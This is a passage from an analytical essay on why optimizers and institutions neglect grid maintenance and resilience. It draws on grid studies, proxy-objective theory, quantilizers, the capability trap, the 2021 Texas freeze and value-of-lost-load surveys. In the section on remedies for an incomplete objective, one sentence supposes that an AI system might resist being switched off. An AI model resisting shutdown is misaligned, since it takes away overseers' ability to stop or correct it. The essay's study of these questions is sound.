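More recently, *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (2026) applies the same three levels to choosing which power plants to run, with the weather as the attacker.

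### Results from two grid studies

Forghani and colleagues compared three plans for a simplified 2030 power system covering Germany and its neighbors, with 25 regions and 56 lines. The first plan assumed that no line ever fails. The second made the same assumption but required each region to have dependable local capacity of at least 1.1 times its peak demand. The third, a robust plan, used simulated outages and guarded against the most expensive ones. They then tested every plan on 1,000 new simulated years.

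When failures were most frequent and repairs took longest, the plan that assumed no failures left some demand unmet in 41 percent of the years. In the worst year it fell short by 1,371 gigawatt-hours (GWh), about seven hours of average demand for the whole system. The plan with the floor never fell short by more than 6 GWh, but it cost 4.7 percent more on average. The robust plan never fell short by more than 2 GWh and cost at most 0.2 percent more than the plan that assumed no failures.

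It managed this mostly by putting equipment in different places. For instance, it spread fuel cells, which make electricity from stored hydrogen, over all 25 regions instead of five, and moved some wind power closer to customers. This is good evidence that specification is what matters, because the technologies and demand were the same in all three plans, and writing the outages into the problem removed nearly all the lost load for very little money.

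However, the 1,000 test years came from the same outage model that produced the robust plan. In that model, lines fail independently of each other and of the weather, and power plants never fail. The results show that an optimizer can protect a grid against the kinds of failure its model includes. The floor didn't use the outage model, and because it made each region nearly self-sufficient, it might do better in a storm that took down many lines at once. The study didn't test this, so some of the 4.7 percent may have gone toward protection that the comparison could not detect.

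How the optimizer's specification describes outages also matters. Forghani and colleagues tested the plan that assumed no failures against frequent 12-hour outages and against 48-hour outages that happened a quarter as often. The average shortfall was about 18 GWh in both cases, but the worst shortfall rose from about 700 GWh with the shorter outages to 867 GWh with the longer ones. A planner given only the share of time each line was out of service would treat the two cases as identical.

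Even with the right objectives, a poor search can miss the best plan. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Long-Term Resiliency Investment Planning under Extreme Weather Uncertainty*, Benjaminson (2026) tested two planning methods for the Boston Consulting Group on artificial power grids. The first grid had 13 lines, four overhead and nine buried. The utility could bury any of the overhead lines to protect them from storms, or upgrade any of the buried ones to reduce the power they lose as heat.

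One method was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best plans it has found. Its two objectives were to minimize heat losses and the power that customers lose in storms. The other method ranked the projects by net present value, meaning benefits minus costs, with later years counting for less.

| First grid | Value ranking | Two-objective search |
|---|---|---|
| Projects chosen | 2 | 7 |
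| Cost of projects | $3,720 | $17,900 |
| Median cost of power lost in storms | $1,310 | $1,450 |
| Cost of heat losses | $994 | $494 |

The two-objective search spent almost five times as much and halved the heat losses, but it did no better against storms, where the difference in losses is well within the noise. It failed to bury one of the two most critical lines. Benjaminson blames a lack of computing time. The search examined only about 15 of the 8,192 possible combinations of projects, with three simulated years for each. The value ranking also had an advantage because it assumed that every overhead line would fail for exactly one summer day a year, which built in a benefit from burying each line.

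This result may reflect a bias toward what is easy to measure, even though resilience was in the objective. Heat losses appear in every simulated year, but burying a line makes a difference only in years when a storm hits it. A search that covers few years will therefore learn about heat losses first. But the evidence is limited. On a second grid, with 113 lines and a somewhat larger search, the two methods had nearly equal storm losses, at $2.10 million and $2.12 million, and the same heat losses.

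On that second grid, one neighborhood gained more from the value ranking and another gained more from the two-objective search. Neither method included a fairness objective, so nobody had decided which neighborhood should benefit.

Benjaminson valued lost power at 25 times the ordinary price in the first test and at about 33 times in the second. In the two-town example, that difference alone would make protecting the Easton line the best project, instead of connecting new customers.

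### Giving maintenance half its weight

Better specification would help little if a planner had to get the weights exactly right, but the example of the crew with 60 hours shows that it may not have to. The true value of the crew's plan was √*x* + √*y*, where *x* is the hours spent on connections and *y* the hours spent on maintenance, so an even split was best. Suppose the planner gives maintenance only half its true weight and maximizes √*x* + ½√*y*.

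The planner's score is highest when one more hour would add the same amount to it in either use. This happens when √*y* is half of √*x*, so maintenance gets a quarter as many hours as connections, or 12 hours to 48. The true value of this plan is 10.39, about 5 percent below the best possible value of 10.95. The loss was 29 percent when the planner left maintenance out.

| Weight on maintenance | Hours with square roots (connections / maintenance) | Loss | Hours with a linear objective | Loss |
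|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36.6 / 23.4 | 0.6% | 60 / 0 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 48 / 12 | 5% | 60 / 0 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 56.5 / 3.5 | 14% | 60 / 0 | 29% |
| 0 | 60 / 0 | 29% | 60 / 0 | 29% |

With a linear objective, *x* + ½*y*, the same mistake gives maintenance no hours, as a one percent error did earlier. With square roots, maintenance still gets some hours even when it is undervalued. So the form of the objective matters as well as its contents. A planner who wants to keep a linear solver can approximate the curve with several straight pieces, giving the first ten hours of maintenance a high value, the next ten a lower one, and so on. Alderson and colleagues handled road congestion in a similar way.

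The bias remains, though. At half weight, maintenance gets 20 percent of the hours instead of 50, so the shortfall *d* is still 0.3. The harm is small because the hours lost are the less valuable ones.

### Disruptions that nobody listed

The robust plans above are only as good as their lists of disruptions. Alderson and colleagues say that resilience means nothing without a context, and that they always ask, "Resilience to what?" Someone must answer that question before the solver starts, and the answer may be wrong. When they asked the operator of an electric grid about losing several components at once, the operator first replied, "Oh, that just can't happen."

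The Union Pacific Railroad suffered severe congestion from June 1997 to December 1998 and nearly went bankrupt. The congestion followed a derailment near Houston that coincided with unscheduled maintenance on an important route, labor trouble on the neighboring Mexican railroad and unusual conditions at competing railroads.

In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described a related problem, which they called highly optimized tolerance. They argued that systems tuned to withstand the shocks their designers expect tend to be fragile to other shocks. In one of their examples, a forest owner knows how often sparks land in each place and lays out firebreaks to save the most timber on average. The best design has many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands of trees where they are rare. If sparks start landing in those stands, a single one can burn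 down a large part of the forest.

The two towns have the same problem on a small scale. A utility that lists only single failures will widen the line between the towns, and both towns will go dark if the two main lines fail together. If it lists pairs of failures, it will protect the Easton line, and 40 MW will survive.

By his 2024 talk, ten years after the tutorial, Alderson was much less confident in this kind of work. He describes the premise that researchers can map and model a system, find its weak points and fix them, and says, "This Is Not Working!!" He argues that nobody can define all threats in advance, and that neither better forecasting nor AI will change this. He also warns that worst-case analysis relies on the operator's own measure of cost, which is often inadequate, and ignores failures that are bad but not the worst.

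He instead wants adaptive capacity, the ability to deal with problems nobody could specify beforehand. He admits that planners would have to invest in it without being able to justify it economically, which is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to include it in an optimizer's objective. Adaptive capacity also depends on maintenance. Alderson points out that an emergency generator doesn't make people resilient if they have no fuel for it, don't know how to use it or haven't maintained it.

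Still, this is only a partial objection to better specification. A planner can reserve ten percent of crew hours for emergencies without knowing what the emergencies will be, and can require spare transformers without predicting which substation will burn. An optimizer will apply such a requirement like any other constraint. But it can't calculate the right amount of slack from a list of events that omits the important ones, so a person has to choose the amount.

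### Plans that look better than they are

Optimization also has a statistical problem, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a planner estimates the value of many plans and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the planner has probably overestimated the chosen plan's value, because overestimating a plan makes it more likely to be chosen.

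The overestimate grows with the number of plans compared. If three plans are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of $10 million, the chosen plan's estimate will be about $8.5 million too high on average. With 100 such plans, it will be about $25 million too high. The overestimate could be larger still for a solver that compares millions of plans, although the plans usually share many of the same errors, which reduces it.

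A utility can count connections fairly accurately, but it can only guess how well a plan would hold up in a rare storm. Most of the errors are in the resilience estimates, so the plan that scores best will tend to be less resilient than it looks. The planner won't necessarily spend too little on resilience, because noisy estimates make some maintenance projects look better than they are, and it may choose more of those. The danger is that the utility will think it is safer than it is and see no need to do more.

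One protection is to test the chosen plan on fresh data. Forghani and colleagues did this because their algorithm picked the candidate with the lowest of many noisy cost estimates. Smith and Winkler recommended adjusting each estimate toward a prior expectation before choosing, with a stronger adjustment for noisier estimates. This could backfire for maintenance. If the planner initially assumes that upkeep does little good, the adjustment will mark down the projects whose benefits are hardest to measure.

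### Remedies for an incomplete objective

No objective will be complete, and the simplest remedy is to set a floor for what it leaves out. Suppose the planner with 60 crew hours still counts only connections but must schedule at least 20 hours of maintenance. It then assigns 40 hours to connections and 20 to maintenance, and the loss falls from 29 percent to 1.4 percent. Any floor between 20 and 40 hours keeps the loss below 1.5 percent, so the person who sets it needs only a rough idea of the right amount.

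A planner has no reason to schedule more maintenance than a floor requires. With 120 hours and the same floor of 20, a planner that avoids unnecessary labor will schedule 60 hours of connections and 20 of maintenance and leave the other 40 unused, for a loss of 21 percent. A floor set in hours can also be impossible to meet. If the crew has only 15 hours, somebody has to decide what to give up. Setting the floor as a share of the hours avoids both problems. If a third must go to maintenance and the waiting list is long enough to fill the rest, the loss is 1.4 percent at any number of hours. But a floor protects only what someone can measure, and, as with PG&E's guardrail for circuit breakers, only if the budget can't override it.

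Another remedy is to keep revising the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved can work in their model. At each stage, the planner finds the attribute where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least. The proxy covers only those two, and all other attributes stay fixed. For example, if the crew is spending 50 hours on connections and 10 on maintenance, another hour of maintenance is worth more than twice as much as another hour of connections, so the planner shifts hours toward maintenance. Under their compactness condition, repeating this process leads to the best feasible state.

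Neth objects that the method requires too much knowledge. The planner must measure every attribute, since any may be needed next, and must know how much each contributes to true utility. But people use proxies because they can't measure these things. The planner must also hold the other attributes constant, which is hard with attributes it can't observe. The proof also depends on compactness, which he considers too strong a condition. He accepts that changing the proxy or using several together can sometimes help, but several proxies can still miss something that nobody can measure.

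These objections are weaker for maintenance than for fairness. A utility knows how many hours its crews spend on upkeep, and it can learn something about the value of those hours from equipment it serviced late. Its estimate will be rough, but the crew example suggests that a rough estimate is enough if the objective has diminishing returns.

A less demanding approach is to stop optimizing when true utility starts to fall, build a better proxy and start again. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. Neth finds this approach plausible for public policy but notes that it may not improve on the starting point, since utility could fall from the first step. There may also be legal or institutional reasons to keep using a failing proxy, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

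His main worry is again that the harm may appear late. If circuit breakers typically last five years without service, a utility that reviews its results every quarter could see 20 good reviews before the failures begin. Stopping works better if the utility watches for early signs, such as overdue inspections, instead of waiting for outages. If the utility uses a solver, it also needs to limit how much the plan can change in one period, because otherwise the whole change could happen at once, with no chance to stop it partway.

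Cross and colleagues favor designs that limit optimization from the start, such as the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring plans, say the best tenth, instead of always taking the top one. The idea is that the very highest scores often come from plans that exploit a flaw in the objective, and plans with good but lower scores are more likely to be sensible.

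How well this works depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the planner with 60 hours counts only connections, and every possible split is equally likely to be on the list. The best tenth of plans have 54 or more hours of connections, and their average loss is 16 percent. This is better than 29 percent, but picking any split at random would lose only about 6 percent. If the list instead consists of schedules that experienced dispatchers have used, with between 20 and 40 hours of connections, the best tenth have at least 38 hours and the loss is below 1.5 percent.

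Taylor's guarantee has the same dependence. A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth can cause, on average, at most ten times as much hidden harm as a random choice from the original list. This is reassuring if the dispatchers' schedules were safe. If they came from a utility that had postponed substation work for years, the quantilizer would be picking from schedules that postponed it, and would probably pick those that postponed it most.

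## The case that institutions decide what is neglected

People neglected maintenance long before AI could plan it. In January 2025, the National Audit Office, which audits the UK government's spending, estimated that government buildings needed at least £49 billion of overdue maintenance. Some of these buildings may not be worth repairing, so some of the delay may be justified. But officials had counted the overdue work and were still putting it off, so a lack of measurement can't fully explain the neglect.

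People who blame institutions for such neglect argue that an AI planner should be compared with the people it would replace, who answer to the same regulators, owners and budget offices. If a utility's staff already give maintenance a fifth of the crew hours when it should get half, an AI planner that does the same also gives it too little time, but it hasn't added to the neglect.

The economist Alec Nove described how output targets distorted Soviet industry. When targets were set in tons, factories made sheet steel and glass too heavy and paper too thick. He also cited a cartoon from the satirical magazine *Krokodil* in which a factory fulfills its monthly plan with one gigantic nail. Switching the target to square meters would have rewarded glass that was too thin.

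The factory managers presumably knew what usable glass looked like, but they still made what the targets rewarded. This fits the institutional view, but it also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which applies to any person or machine that maximizes an incomplete proxy. Changing the institution would distinguish the two views more clearly. If institutions are the cause, the same software should neglect upkeep under one regulator and protect it under another.

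### What voters reward

Elected officials need votes, which can be a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether US voters reward the president's party for disaster relief and for preparedness. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending in each county over the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself across elections, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result there.

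Voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, and the government spent roughly $27,000 on relief for each extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief.

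Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 over the long run. Their standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first figure, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The estimated returns suggest that it spent too little on preparedness, though the next project might do less good than the average one, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.

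The study doesn't support the obvious explanation that voters are shortsighted. The results were similar when Healy and Malhotra counted only spending in the year before the election, and voters didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. These tests are indirect, because a levee finished before an election may still not prove its worth until years later. Who received the money was a better predictor. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris.

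So voters don't simply prefer what is easy to measure. Clearing debris has immediate results, and anyone can count the truckloads, but it seems to win no votes. An AI planner told to maximize the president's votes would learn to send checks, and it would neglect some visible, measurable work as well as the levees.

### The capability trap

Neglect can also result from decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies to describe the "capability trap."

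In their model, output depends on hours worked and on capability, or how much each hour produces. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. When output falls short of the target, managers press for more work. Workers cut their breaks and work overtime, and once they have no spare time left, they take hours from maintenance. Output rises immediately, because equipment doesn't wear out the day someone skips a service. Later, capability falls, and output falls with it. Managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

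Suppose a crew has 50 hours a week. It spends 40 on repairs, at one repair an hour, and 10 on maintaining its trucks and tools. The manager wants 45 repairs a week, so the crew moves five hours from maintenance to repairs. From then on, the crew's speed drops each week by one percent of its original level. In the first 13 weeks, it completes about 550 repairs instead of 520, and the quarterly report looks good. But by week 13 it is completing slightly fewer than 40 a week, and in the second quarter it completes only about 474.

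Managers rarely learn from this, and Repenning and Sterman explain why with an example in which managers need six more hours of work per week from each employee. Employees find two of those hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting maintenance and training. The managers see only that pressure produced six hours, so they overestimate by a factor of three how much their staff had been slacking. When output falls months later, they conclude that people are slacking again.

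Employees often make the error worse by hiding what they cut. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and concealed known defects. Companies also promote people who rescue projects in a crisis, so over time more of their senior managers have succeeded that way.

In the capability trap, managers may sincerely want the maintenance done, and some in the case studies were running expensive improvement programs. They misread the evidence because the benefit of skipping maintenance appears before the harm. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, by contrast, workers neglect their machines because the bonus rewards only output.

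The evidence for the trap comes mainly from case studies and simulations that illustrate the theory rather than test it. It doesn't show how common the trap is outside the companies Repenning and Sterman studied. A later paper, *The Capability Trap*, extends the idea to public systems, but its example of the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis is weak, because federal investigators blamed the collapse mainly on steel connecting plates that the bridge's designers had made too thin. PG&E's substations are a better example, because the company was spending twice its planned amount on emergency replacements while replacing almost no batteries in advance.

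### Who sets the horizon

A planner can also neglect maintenance because of how far ahead it looks. Suppose servicing a transformer costs 1 at the end of each year for five years. Doing all five services prevents a loss of 8 at the end of year five, but the loss still happens if any service is missed. The discount rate is 10 percent a year, so a cost of 1.10 next year counts the same as a cost of 1 today.

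| Discount rate | Present value of servicing costs | Present value of loss prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.79 | 4.97 | Service |
| 20% | 2.99 | 3.22 | Service |
| 25% | 2.69 | 2.62 | Don't service |

Discounting favors neglect only at rates above about 23.7 percent. Public bodies normally use far lower rates, so discounting alone would not often justify neglect this costly.

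But people can act as if they had a high discount rate. An official might weigh all five years equally but have a one-in-five chance of changing jobs each year, and care only about what happens while in the job. Each year then counts for 80 percent as much as the year before, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 25 percent. At that rate, the official decides against servicing.

The horizon can matter even more than the discount rate. A planner with a four-year horizon counts four service costs and no benefit, so it doesn't service the transformer at any discount rate. Replanning every year doesn't help. When the planner runs again after the first year, its horizon includes the loss at the end of year five, but the crew has already missed a service and can no longer prevent that loss.

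An institution chooses the four-year horizon, perhaps to match a budget, and nothing about AI requires it. California's regulator, for example, sets PG&E's general budget four years at a time. The usual remedy is to give the planner credit for equipment that is in good condition when the horizon ends. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a transformer with four services behind it is worth 6.36 at the end of year four, because one more payment of 1 will prevent the loss of 8. Adding that credit makes servicing worthwhile even for the four-year planner. But somebody has to estimate the credit, and an institution that wants to spend less on maintenance can set it low.

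### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, a long freeze hit Texas and neighboring states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that over 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

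For more than two days, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand. It cut off customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In the early hours of February 15, its operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 MW of power plants from disconnecting automatically, which might have blacked out the whole system.

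The power industry had plenty of warning before the 2021 Texas blackouts. Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) calls the event "extremely similar" to cold spells in 1989, 2011 and 2014. After blackouts in 2011, a federal review made 26 recommendations. It advised plant owners to inspect insulation and the heating cables that keep pipes from freezing, put up windbreaks and train staff every winter. It also asked grid companies to identify which gas facilities needed power in an emergency.

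A review of the 2014 cold spell again recommended that owners update their winter preparations. A third review, of a near miss in 2018, proposed mandatory standards, which the federal regulator approved only in 2021, after the disaster.

The 2011 advice was cheap to follow. Golding, Kumar and Mertens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, write in *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* that no law after 2011 required winter preparation. They estimate that installing the recommended equipment at all 162 of the state's gas-fired plants would cost at most $95 million. Preparing new oil and gas wells would cost another $85 million to $200 million a year. They value the electricity lost in the 2021 freeze at $4.3 billion, so if such a freeze comes once a decade, preventing that loss would be worth up to $430 million a year.

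Their figure for the lost electricity leaves out most of what people suffered. It values power at $6,733 per megawatt-hour for businesses but only $117.60 for households. A home that normally draws one kilowatt and loses power for 70 hours in freezing weather therefore counts for about $8. Golding and colleagues also give early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the total economic loss. Prevention looks worthwhile even on the narrow measure, so Texas didn't need a better measure of suffering to see that it should insulate its power plants.

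The Texas market paid generators mainly for the electricity they sold, not for keeping plants ready. The Dallas Fed notes in another article that competition had lowered prices, but that companies gave little attention to insulating equipment against rare cold when they weren't required to prepare for winter. One possible conclusion is that the market got no resilience because it rewarded throughput.

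But the market did reward plants for running in a crisis. During a shortage, the price could rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so a 500 MW plant that ran for 70 hours at that price would sell $315 million worth of power. The 2011 estimate for winter equipment was at most $500,000 per plant. An owner who had sold the power in advance would not earn the full amount, but still had a strong reason to keep the plant running, because if it failed, the owner might have to buy replacement power at the shortage price.

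The inquiry's findings suggest why this wasn't enough. Only 26 generating units in Texas (7 percent) had no winter plan, so most owners apparently thought they had prepared. Yet across the whole region, 81 percent of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum the owner said the unit could handle. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021) adds that protecting just four types of component could have reduced outages in ERCOT's territory by 67 percent.

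Power plants also ran short of gas, which their owners could not prevent by insulating pipes. Freezing problems caused 44 percent of the failures and fuel problems another 31 percent. Some blackouts worsened the shortage by cutting power to gas wells and processing plants. Golding and colleagues consider these power cuts the bigger disruption to gas supply. But FERC attributes 43 percent of the fall in gas production to freezing and bad weather, and about 22 percent to loss of power.

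A comparison with a neighboring grid also weakens the case against the Texas market. In the Southwest Power Pool, north of Texas, utilities mostly recover their costs through regulated rates, yet 15 percent of generating units had no winter plan, about twice the Texas share. The Texas units without plans were larger, averaging about 140 MW against 40 MW, but the way Texas paid for power can't be the only reason units lacked plans. Littlechild and Kiesling (2021), in *Hayek and the Texas blackout*, ask whether the market or its regulators failed, and conclude that Texas needed to revise its shortage prices.

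FERC and NERC recommended changing the institutions through mandatory rules. Plant owners would have to protect vulnerable components, train staff each year and correct the causes of any freeze failure. They would also have an opportunity to recover the cost of upgrades. Lo Prete and Blumsack (2023) agree that poor preparation and inadequate gas supply were the root causes, but they argue that strengthening equipment won't be enough.

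Nearly two years later, the Dallas Fed judged that the grid was in better shape. A cold snap around Christmas 2022 caused no rolling blackouts in Texas, though power plants and gas facilities still failed. This is some evidence that new rules helped, but the two cold spells were not equally severe.

If a generating company had used a solver in 2020, the solver's recommendation would have depended on its inputs. Given only a few mild winters, it would not have recommended insulation. If its scenarios had included a repeat of 2011, with a ten percent chance each year and a shortage price of $9,000, it would probably have recommended the equipment, even allowing for a good chance that no gas would arrive. People had this information for ten years and often didn't act on it, so an AI planner could have been less biased than the human planners it replaced.

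### What an AI planner might change

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) argues that getting AI systems to serve human values is mainly a problem of governance. LaCroix says that misalignment can come from the objective, from information the principal lacks, or from conflicts between principals, and that fixing one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. On this view, the right question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

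Texas had all three problems before any AI was involved. Plant owners earned money by selling power, but their customers also needed power in a freeze. The grid operator couldn't rely on the temperatures at which owners said their plants would run. Plant owners, gas producers and households wanted different things and had not agreed on who should pay for winter protection, so a better objective for one power plant would not have kept the gas wells running.

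LaCroix presents this as a complement to technical work, and it doesn't imply that AI would change nothing. An AI planner might pursue a bad target harder than people do. In the capability trap, a crew gives up most of its maintenance only after repeated rounds of pressure, whereas a solver can drop it in one step.

People also quietly correct bad targets. Soviet factories employed unofficial fixers, called *tolkachi*, who used favors and barter to get supplies the plan had failed to provide. An experienced dispatcher might service a worn breaker on the way to another job, even though the work earns no credit. A company that replaces the dispatcher with an AI planner could lose this correction without ever having known about it.

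The earlier example of the crew with 60 hours shows how much this could matter. Suppose management counts only connections, but the dispatchers quietly keep 10 hours for maintenance. The plan is then about 7 percent worse than the best one. A solver that follows the official target exactly leaves no hours for maintenance, and the loss rises to 29 percent, even though the institution's goals haven't changed.

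Suppose management requires 20 hours of maintenance, but the dispatchers, under pressure to connect customers, quietly do only 10. The loss is again about 7 percent. Here, a solver that schedules all 20 hours reduces the loss to 1.4 percent. So whether stricter obedience helps depends on how staff were using their discretion. Repenning and Sterman found people using it to skip maintenance and hide it, so one can't assume that human discretion usually protects upkeep. LaCroix expects conflicts over values and gaps in information to grow as AI systems become more general and affect more people, which would make either kind of change harder to notice.

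Software, such as the maintenance tools some grid companies now use, could also make postponed maintenance more visible. A scheduling program can record every service it postpones and where the hours went. In Repenning and Sterman's example, such a record would show managers that four of the six extra hours came from maintenance and training. The program could also simulate each plan over a longer period. For the transformer, looking five years ahead instead of four would reveal the loss of 8 before the crew missed its first service.

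Better information might change what voters support. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study suggesting that people oppose such spending because they lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not because they have never experienced a disaster. A utility could give them some of that information by publishing a monthly list of the work it has postponed.

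But visibility has often not been enough. The UK government knew about its maintenance backlog, PG&E had calculated how many breakers it needed to replace, and Texas had a decade of published warnings. A log can become another target. If managers punish crews for overdue services, crews have a reason to record inspections they never did. An AI planner that relies on the log will then schedule the next five years as if the equipment were sound.

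## Whether hard-to-quantify values can be given numbers

Better specification works only if somebody can supply the numbers. A solver can easily weigh a spare transformer against new connections if the utility can put a reasonable price on everything it cares about. When a value has no defensible price, the utility has to leave it out of the formula or guess its weight, and the theorems about omitted attributes and slightly wrong weights then apply.

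Some values are measurable, but nobody has measured them. A crew can test a circuit breaker and record its condition, but the test takes crew hours. A solver that treats its current estimates as fixed will never schedule a test, because its formula includes those hours but no benefit. To count the benefit, the formula has to include what the utility would do with the result. Suppose a breaker has a 15 percent chance of failing, a failure costs 50 and a replacement costs 10. Leaving the breaker alone costs 7.5 on average, which is less than replacing it. But if a test costs 1 and shows for certain whether the breaker would fail, testing every breaker and replacing only the bad ones costs an average of 2.5 per breaker.

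Planners can estimate the probability of a rare disaster only with a wide margin of error. A utility with 30 years of records and no ice storm that cut its main line can't conclude that such storms are very rare. Even if the chance were 9.5 percent a year, the utility would have a one-in-twenty chance of going 30 years without one. The records alone are consistent with one such storm every eleven years or one every thousand years, and the benefit of preparing is about ninety times as large in the first case. Weather models and records from neighboring regions can narrow the range, but rarely to a single figure.

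People disagree in principle about other values. Suppose 1,000 customers in Northside each lose power for 2 hours a year, and 100 customers in Southside each lose it for 20 hours. A crew has time to save every Northside customer one hour or every Southside customer eight. Helping Northside saves 1,000 customer-hours and helping Southside saves 800, so helping Northside improves the usual reliability statistics more. Anyone who thinks the worst-served customers should come first will favor Southside. Better data won't settle the disagreement, because both groups accept the same numbers.

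Attachment to a place is even harder to quantify. Around 1970, the Roskill Commission was choosing a site for a third London airport, and its economists valued a Norman church at the amount of its fire insurance. The figure was precise, but it had little to do with what the parishioners would lose.

### The price of an outage

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a project's effects in money, discounts the later ones and compares total benefits with total costs. The main benefit of a power line is often preventing outages. Customers don't buy reliability separately, so economists estimate the *value of lost load*, which is the harm an outage does to customers divided by the electricity they would have used during it. If a household would pay $6 to avoid an outage during which it would have used 3 kilowatt-hours, its value of lost load is $2 per kilowatt-hour, or $2,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

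Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) gives estimates for most of Texas. A subcontractor emailed customers a survey in spring 2024 that asked each respondent to consider eight outages that differed in length, season and time of day. Households answered questions about what they would pay to avoid each outage, and businesses estimated what it would cost them. The estimates below are in dollars per MWh for an outage that starts without warning on a weekday afternoon.

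| Length of outage | Homes | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,964 | 666,907 | 22,721 | 35,685 |
| 4 hours | 2,039 | 253,454 | 8,064 | 13,340 |
| 16 hours | 1,091 | 239,280 | 9,463 | 13,581 |

ERCOT recommended using the one-hour average, about $35,000, for planning.

Suppose the only line to a district fails for four hours every year, and customers go without 100 MWh. A backup line would prevent this for $2 million a year, which is worth spending if lost power is valued at more than $20,000 per MWh. At ERCOT's recommended value, the line prevents $3.5 million of harm a year, so the utility should build it. At the four-hour average from the same survey, it prevents only $1.3 million, which doesn't justify the cost. The figure is $0.2 million if all the customers are households and $25 million if they are all small businesses.

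These differences come from the choice of row and column in the table, not from sampling error, and whoever makes that choice largely decides whether the line gets built. In this example, the four-hour average matches the outage better, and the composition of the district matters most.

The small-business figure is so high partly because small businesses use little electricity, so the moderate losses per outage that Brattle found for them become a very large value per MWh. A planner that minimized the total cost of a four-hour outage at these values would keep power on for 1 MW of small shops rather than 100 MW of homes, a choice that could be right as accounting but that few city councils would want to defend.

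NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* describes another way values per MWh can mislead. British customers care more about avoiding outages in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity in winter, so the winter value per MWh is lower. A planner that scheduled shutdowns for the season with the lower value per MWh would cut people off in winter, when they mind most. NERA asks whether the industry should stop quoting the value per MWh.

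Estimates can also depend heavily on who answers the survey. For *Values of Customer Reliability 2024*, the Australian Energy Regulator surveyed nearly 6,000 homes and businesses but had only 37 usable responses from the very largest businesses. Its estimate of the value of reliability for very large industrial sites fell from A$117.99 per kilowatt-hour in 2019 to A$12.22 in 2024. Only about a fifth of the very large businesses in the 2024 sample had also been in the 2019 sample, so much of this fall may be due to the change in respondents. The household value, which is based on a far larger sample, rose from A$29.02 to A$41.48 after inflation.

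A common method doesn't guarantee comparable numbers either. European Union law prescribes how member states should calculate the value of lost load, but Kapeller, Kulawik and colleagues (2026) found substantial departures from the method in the 13 countries they examined.

### When the power stays off for days

These values mostly describe short outages, while resilience is mainly about long ones. Brattle's estimates stop at 16 hours, but some Texans went without power for up to four days in 2021. Multiplying a short-outage value by more hours misstates the cost of a long outage, because the harm comes in steps. For *Value of Network Resilience 2024*, the AER talked to Australians who had been through long outages. Their costs jumped when refrigerated food spoiled, usually after 12 to 36 hours, and again when they bought or rented a generator. Households with septic tanks faced another jump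 when the tanks filled up.

The AER considered six ways of pricing outages longer than 12 hours, including follow-up surveys after real disasters. It chose to multiply the ordinary value by a factor that depends on the outage's length, and capped the result for households at A$3,500, based on the cost of alternatives such as backup generators. It called this a pragmatic choice under a tight deadline and planned to replace it. Some of those it consulted thought the multiples were too high and others too low. The Justice and Equity Centre (2024), which represents consumers, objected that nobody had shown customers were willing to pay more to avoid long outages, and that the method would raise bills by allowing more spending than customers wanted.

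So a rough price for resilience can be too high as well as too low. The British distributor Electricity North West takes a more detailed approach. Its *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts with the value of lost load and adds estimates for harms that short outages don't cause, using a list of ten cost factors for households. This should be more accurate than a multiple if the list is good, though any harm missing from it still counts as zero.

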